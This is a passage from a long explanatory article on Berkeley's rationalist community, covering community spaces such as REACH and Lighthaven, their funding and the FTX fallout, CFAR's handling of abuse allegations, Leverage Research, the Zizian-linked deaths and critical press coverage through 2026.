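In the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), Spikes reported 909 sign-ins between 26 April and 30 August, about seven a day, and roughly 300 different visitors. She guessed that at least a fifth of visits went unrecorded. Rent came to about $21 per recorded visit at the old rate and $28 at the new one, before subtracting guest-room income. Arnold had valued a good meetup at no less than $10 a person, so REACH was worth its rent only if many visits were worth much more than that.

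REACH probably helped some newcomers join the community. About 40 people answered a survey that July. One visitor reported making a friend they wouldn't otherwise have met, and another said that co-hosting a meetup had become less intimidating. Respondents also complained about clutter, crowding and not knowing when they could drop in. Spikes, who posted as stardust, thought at least five people had become much more involved in the community because of REACH. She used its events to decide whom she trusted enough to invite to private ones. This gave newcomers a way into private events that they had lacked, although the hosts still decided whom to invite.

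Money was still tight in September, when pledges of $4,478 a month and about $1,500 from the rooms together almost exactly matched the rent, with nothing left to pay a manager. Spikes had taken a part-time job elsewhere. She then reported grants of $24,000 from BERI in October, $5,000 from the EA Meta Fund in November and $14,000 from CEA in December. BERI's grant paid her salary, and CEA's would cover a little over two months' rent.

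REACH was a public space, so it also needed rules about whom to exclude, and it had to make them up as it went. In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH* (2018), Hoffman withdrew his support because in June Spikes had asked a close friend of his to stay away, and months later nobody had investigated or told him why. He thought this would be fine in someone's home but not in a community space. Spikes replied that she had received reports in confidence, had no experience of investigations and had set up an elected panel to handle them. The panel had taken a more urgent case first, and she regretted the delay. Hoffman's complaint about the delay was reasonable, but Spikes couldn't have fully explained her decision without breaking the confidence of the people who had made the reports.

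It is unclear when or why REACH closed. Its lease ended in August 2019, more than six months before California's first pandemic lockdown. REACH may have renewed the lease and then closed because of the pandemic, or it may have run out of money or organisers first.

### Lightcone's offices

The next big shared space was much better funded and much harder to enter. Lightcone Infrastructure, which grew out of the LessWrong team, opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. Members had keycards and could bring guests. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, more than REACH's rent would have come to in a year and a half. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total, including those who came only for parties.

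Lightcone closed the offices on 24 March 2023. Its head, Habryka, had come to doubt that the movement around him was doing good, and his doubts grew much stronger after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. He also thought the offices had strengthened a social hierarchy. He had felt pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, had given in to it, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. Even he worried about being left out of an inner circle, so newcomers probably had a poor chance of being included.

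His colleague Ben Pace was instead disappointed that members did little to help each other grow, and that few new projects came out of the offices except among people who already knew each other well. He wanted something closer to a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different groups, and Lightcone already had a site where it could try this.

### An inn, a loan and FTX's money

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, for $16.5 million in early November 2022. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, lent Lightcone $20 million against the property, which left $3.5 million for repairs. The work uncovered a lot of water damage and mould. Habryka later put total spending beyond the hotel's purchase price at $7 million to $8 million, including $1.2 million for a neighbouring property. Most of the money not covered by the loan came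 from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his donations.

FTX filed for bankruptcy a week after the purchase. Its charitable foundation had spent much of 2022 discussing the purchase with CFAR, which was then Lightcone's legal parent. Habryka said FTX had given Lightcone about $4 million in grants, and Lightcone had spent nearly all of it on the offices, LessWrong and a related forum before the collapse. The bankruptcy estate sued CFAR to recover money for FTX's creditors. According to Habryka, the estate had already rejected an offer of a large share of Lightcone's assets without making a counter-offer.

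The two sides eventually settled. Tallinn and an affiliated company provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to give Lightcone Infrastructure only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends until he has held back $1.29 million. Lightcone has become a separate nonprofit.

Habryka thought the campus had turned out to be worth buying even without FTX, but that nobody would have risked funding it if FTX's money hadn't been around. In late 2024 he valued it at about $20 million, the size of the loan, although a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million.

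### Lighthaven

The renovated inn opened for bookings in 2023 as Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure advertised seven buildings with beds for up to 80 people and room for conferences of 600. Retreats and conferences cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day. Groups whose work Lightcone thought was good for the world could get large discounts or use the venue for free, while customers whose alternatives were expensive might pay more than the listed price.

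Lighthaven's income now covers most of its costs. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the campus had brought in about $3.2 million that year and cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest on Tallinn's loan. Donations covered the difference, another $1 million in interest that Lightcone had put off from 2024, and about $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects. Habryka wrote that if the appeal raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 in donations.

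Lighthaven expected revenue of $3.5 million in 2026, which might be enough to cover the interest, but as of June it had few bookings for the autumn. Tallinn is both the lender and one of the main donors, and some of what other people give to Lightcone goes to his company as interest. But he also let Lightcone postpone a whole year's payment, which a bank might not have done.

In 2026 the campus hosts conferences and retreats, rents out offices and sells hotel stays. It held more than 35 programmes and large events in the year before, nearly all of them run by other organisations. Lightcone itself ran two in 2025. LessOnline, an annual gathering for bloggers and their readers, drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. In November, 41 writers paid to live at Lighthaven for Inkhaven, where they had to publish a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that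 appeared on LessWrong that month.

For someone organising an event, Lighthaven is far better than REACH was. It has paid staff, proper bedrooms and enough space to hold a talk without disturbing people who are working. It is less useful to a newcomer without a project, because most of what happens there requires a ticket, a booking or a place on a programme. At REACH, people could turn up on a weekday with a laptop and see who was there. Arnold had noticed in 2018 that people came to Berkeley for a big event, got excited, and a few weeks later wondered what to do next. Lighthaven adds more big events. A regular open evening there can do much of what REACH's meetups did, but it doesn't give people somewhere to go on the other days of the week.

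## What have journalists, former members and critics said?

The first magazine articles about the community treated it mainly as a new kind of self-help. Jennifer Kahn's "The Happiness Code", which The New York Times published in January 2016, presented CFAR's workshops as an approach to self-improvement that was taking off in Silicon Valley. A Vice profile in May said that CFAR "teaches people to think more like computers", according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

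By 2021 reporters were more interested in the community's influence. That February the Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", in which Cade Metz presented Scott Alexander's blog as a guide to how people in the technology industry think and emphasized its tolerance for arguments about race and intelligence. Alexander had taken the blog offline the previous June because Metz planned to print his full name. Alexander complained that the article tied him to the political scientist Charles Murray's views on race by citing a post in which he had agreed with Murray about poverty.

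The community became more newsworthy in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME and Bloomberg Businessweek published investigations of sexual misconduct in early 2023. Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", published in The New Yorker in March 2024, described Katja Grace's social circle in Berkeley as one side in an argument over what should happen to AI. In 2025 the Times covered a series of killings.

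Some of the most detailed criticism has come from inside the community. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan's August 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, describes the community as often hostile to outsiders. Brennan is a rationalist and knew several interviewees personally, which probably made their answers franker but also gave Brennan a reason to protect friends.

### CFAR's disputes council

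In January 2018 a former partner of Brent Dill accused him of abuse. Dill had attended two CFAR workshops and helped run three other events. The complaint went to CFAR's Alumni Community Disputes Council, which CFAR had appointed the year before to hear disputes and recommend who should be kept out of its events. The council had three unpaid members, one of whom worked for CFAR. In April it recommended against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice.

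The leaders ruled without knowing what the abuse allegations were, because the council had left them out of its report to protect people's privacy. CFAR later admitted that the report repeated Dill's account of himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release", which should have made the leaders suspicious. Dill came to at least two more parties after CFAR workshops while the complaint was on file or after the council had dismissed it.

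In September 2018 three posts on Medium made the allegations public. The council responded by emailing some community members. The email named the accuser, who had trusted the council to be discreet, and falsely claimed that the council had already known everything in the posts. That claim made the council's narrow recommendation about events look like a verdict on all the accusations. Two days later CFAR provisionally banned Dill, disbanded the council and apologised.

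CFAR's executive director published a longer postmortem in March 2019. CFAR now considered it credible that Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. Many staff had found him manipulative well before the complaint and had kept him out of some events, but without a consistent policy. They still let him help at a 2017 summer programme for high-school students, where he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. He persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in, and by then the student had decided not to go. CFAR didn't believe any student had been harmed. It barred Dill only from its youth programmes, which it came to regard as a mistake.

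CFAR gave two main causes. It had put a lot of work into its curriculum and very little into checking guests and volunteers, and it had relied on the judgment of staff whom Dill was trying to manipulate. It also hadn't made sure the council looked up how to investigate abuse, so the council had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. CFAR knew of no serious harm directly from Dill's contact with it, but many people said they had met him at its events or trusted him more because he was there.

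Admissions this specific are unusual and were plainly difficult to make. But CFAR was investigating itself, and the postmortem doesn't explain why three volunteers had the job. REACH had a similar problem the same year, when Spikes couldn't explain an exclusion without betraying a confidence. At CFAR, secrecy also kept the facts from the only people who could act on them.

### The allegations of 2023

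In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. A month later Ellen Huet interviewed eight women for Bloomberg Businessweek about the overlapping communities of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and concluded that harassment and abuse there were distressingly common. In response to TIME's article, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it already knew about some of the cases and had acted on them. A trustee of one of the movement's main charities recognised himself in one of the accounts, apologised and left the board.

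Some members objected that the reporters hadn't compared the community with any other. They hadn't, and interviews with people who come forward can't show how common misconduct is. One of Brennan's interviewees made a similar point about the community's troubles in general, suggesting that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". But a woman deciding whether to report someone doesn't need to know how common misconduct is elsewhere. In Berkeley the same few hundred people were often each other's housemates, colleagues and funders, so the man she complained about might have a say in her next job or home. This would make complaining risky even if misconduct were no more common than average.

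### Leverage Research and the 2021 accounts

Leverage Research was an independent research organisation in the Bay Area that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was meant to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew diagrams of each other's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolves to tell the truth and then states what they really believe. Brennan warns that a person who was briefly irritated might report that they didn't love their partner, take this as a discovery and end the relationship.

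In October 2021 a former employee of Leverage published a long account of working there. She described intense psychological work with people who also had power over her job, a belief that the group might be the only one able to save the world, and lasting distress after she left. Geoff Anders, who ran Leverage, responded with a public letter expressing sympathy for people who had bad experiences.

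A few days later Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote on LessWrong that parts of this reminded her of MIRI and CFAR. She described secrecy about research, constant talk of the world ending soon and several mental health crises among people she knew. Scott Alexander replied that the crises were concentrated in one small circle and that MIRI's management wasn't the main cause. Taylor disputed his account, and he later qualified it. Other commenters complained that the comparison made Leverage look more normal than it was. Taylor saw the atmosphere at MIRI firsthand, but both she and Alexander could do little more than guess why particular people had become ill.

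### Brennan's explanation

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups that developed very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. To find out why, Brennan spoke to ten people associated with such groups, including Leverage and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Dill.

Brennan's explanation starts with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which Brennan thinks imply that there is an art of thinking better, and that anyone who learns it can solve their problems and help decide humanity's future. Newcomers then find ordinary people using ideas from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Most newcomers adjust, but others keep looking for someone who can deliver what they thought the essays had promised. If they choose the wrong person, those with mental illness, no job or nowhere affordable to live find it hardest to leave, and high Bay Area rents make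 leaving harder.

Brennan also gives the group's beliefs more weight than does academic work that treats a cult's doctrine as an excuse for control. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on whatever an argument implies, even when this breaks a social rule. If the argument is wrong, someone who acts on it does more damage than someone who merely agrees with it. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction, and can't get a job preventing it, may put up with a great deal from a group that offers them a role in the effort. Dill reportedly convinced some people that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him was worthwhile.

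Brennan's best evidence comes from comparing groups with similar members. The fellows at the institute's old Santa Clara house also thought the future depended on them. Mike Blume, one of the fellows, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and Brennan thinks the people around him helped him learn real skills and become less depressed. When Brennan asked about daily life, a member of a group that turned out well remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job. People from the groups that went wrong remembered ten-hour conversations, including one about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. The same difference appeared within Leverage, where a team launching a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal. Teams that spent their days analysing each other did not, and some came to believe in demons and fought each other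 with occult rituals.

Steadier people may have chosen the practical projects, which weakens the comparison, but it is still more informative than a list of disasters because it includes groups that shared the ideas and turned out fine. Isolation also played a part. Leverage's researchers lived together, dated each other and got their meals and therapy through work. They had to defend their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them. Brennan advises friends of people in such groups to stay in touch and not make them justify themselves.

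Brennan thinks CFAR avoided the worst of this because it tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. Salamon's own judgment is harsher, since she has said that she harmed a few people by probing their minds.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group named after Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. The authorities call LaSota the leader, but her lawyers say in court filings that she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Leslie recounts in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (2025) that LaSota studied computer science, spent a lot of time on LessWrong and moved to the Bay Area, saying she aimed to save the world. Salamon told The New York Times that LaSota and her friends had hoped to be main characters in the story of AI safety, found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway.

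The group turned against CFAR years before anyone died. On 15 November 2019, LaSota and three others, wearing Guy Fawkes masks, protested at a CFAR alumni reunion at a camp in the woods north of San Francisco. They frightened nearby children. Police sent SWAT teams, closed miles of highway and arrested all four. The reunion resumed the next day. The protest followed months of accusations against CFAR's leaders. A former executive director defended Salamon that December against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations", and LessWrong banned LaSota and another protester from commenting.

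Since 2022, authorities have linked the group to six deaths. Two of the deaths followed a rent dispute in Vallejo, north of Berkeley. Prosecutors allege that tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in 2022. Lind shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, who had been at the 2019 protest. Alexander Leatham, another of the protesters, and Suri Dao face trial over the attack and Borhanian's death, and a judge had confirmed a trial date by April 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025).

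Lind, 82, was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025, before he could testify. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, with capital murder and allege that he wanted to silence a witness, as Open Vallejo reported in *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). Snyder pleaded not guilty in March 2025, according to Hopkins (2025).

Three days after Lind's death, a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a shootout that killed a border patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer complained in July 2026 that prosecutors had shared little evidence in 18 months, as Vermont Business Magazine reported in *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). In September the judge held the first hearing in more than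 a year and said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself. Keays reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) that the judge had set the next hearing for 23 November.

The other two who died were Richard and Rita Zajko, who were shot in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder and conspiracy. The district attorney said he was certain that she was in the house and had arranged the killings, but didn't know who else was involved (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Zajko denies it and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Prosecutors also accuse her of supplying the gun used to kill Maland (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

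Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Fenton reported in November 2026 that LaSota would represent herself in that case (*Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). None of the reported charges against LaSota is for a killing.

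The 2019 break is good evidence that CFAR and MIRI had no control over the group and did not want to be associated with it. It is much weaker evidence that the community's ideas had nothing to do with the violence, because people can fall out with an institution and keep its way of thinking. Brennan says the members held an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it for years before the first death. Brennan also says Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog, so her hold over him would not easily explain his alleged crime.

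That argument assumes that Snyder and the others did what prosecutors say, and no former members have come forward to explain how the group worked. Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative. Thousands of people have read about decision theory on LessWrong without hurting anyone, so the idea can't be enough by itself to lead someone to violence. It may have been dangerous mainly to people who had already cut themselves off from anyone likely to talk them out of it.

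### Speakers at Lighthaven

In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in The Guardian that Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven, had given a platform to several speakers who had promoted eugenics or racist ideas about intelligence. The article also publicised the FTX estate's claim against Lightcone. Manifest's organisers, from the prediction-market company Manifold, replied that these speakers were a small part of the programme and had been invited because they were interesting on other subjects. Some attendees were also unhappy. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the speakers had attracted people with similar views to the conference.

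Lightcone didn't choose the speakers, and other groups run nearly all the events at Lighthaven. But Lightcone gives discounts to groups whose work it approves of, so it can't claim to be as neutral as a hotel. The community Constantin praised for its tolerance of weirdos will also tend to attract people other hosts have turned away. Each invitation may be defensible by itself, but some people stay away because of the guest list, and attendance figures don't count them.

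### The hostile commentary of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By one count, the post had more than a hundred million views within a day, and over two dozen members of Congress called for action. Several writers then wrote about the rationalist community, where such warnings had been common for years.

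Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argued that the public can't judge the warning without knowing the people behind it. He accused the community of fostering abusive psychological experiments, race science and sympathy for autocracy. He also described the December 2025 winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley, where Ray Arnold told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think humanity would survive. Duncan claimed that friendships, romances and grants connect the organisations now asking for the public's trust, but he didn't allege a conspiracy.

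That claim is largely true, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence, because twenty people who share houses, funders and a reading list don't have twenty independent opinions. But the claim has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and some prominent people who think it is, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to the question from outside the community.

*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) made the bluntest attack. For the insult in the title, Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee who used the same phrase online. The phrase shows the employee's low opinion of Yudkowsky's social circle, but it isn't evidence of a cult. The employee also called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century. Brennan, who has interviewed people from actual high-pressure groups, says that Yudkowsky shows little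 interest in running one and has kept his distance from Berkeley's community-building since the first group house.

Gyges's claims about Yudkowsky's influence are better supported. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Gyges also notes that Yudkowsky advised Senator Bernie Sanders on AI in 2026. But Gyges overstates Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME by describing it as a call to risk nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large AI training runs, which are a small part of AI research.

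In *Public hands*, a mocking report in the Oakland Review of Books, Thornton (2026) describes an evening at Lighthaven for people afraid of AI. Thornton remarks that the people there are "maybe having orgies" and links to an earlier version of Gyges's post. Thornton's own observations are better evidence. The moderator told a crowd of about seventy that there were 500 of them. Later he asked anyone sceptical of the danger to raise a hand, and told those who did to follow a panelist to another room. Thornton took this as a way of getting rid of doubters, though the organisers may have wanted the panelist to debate them.
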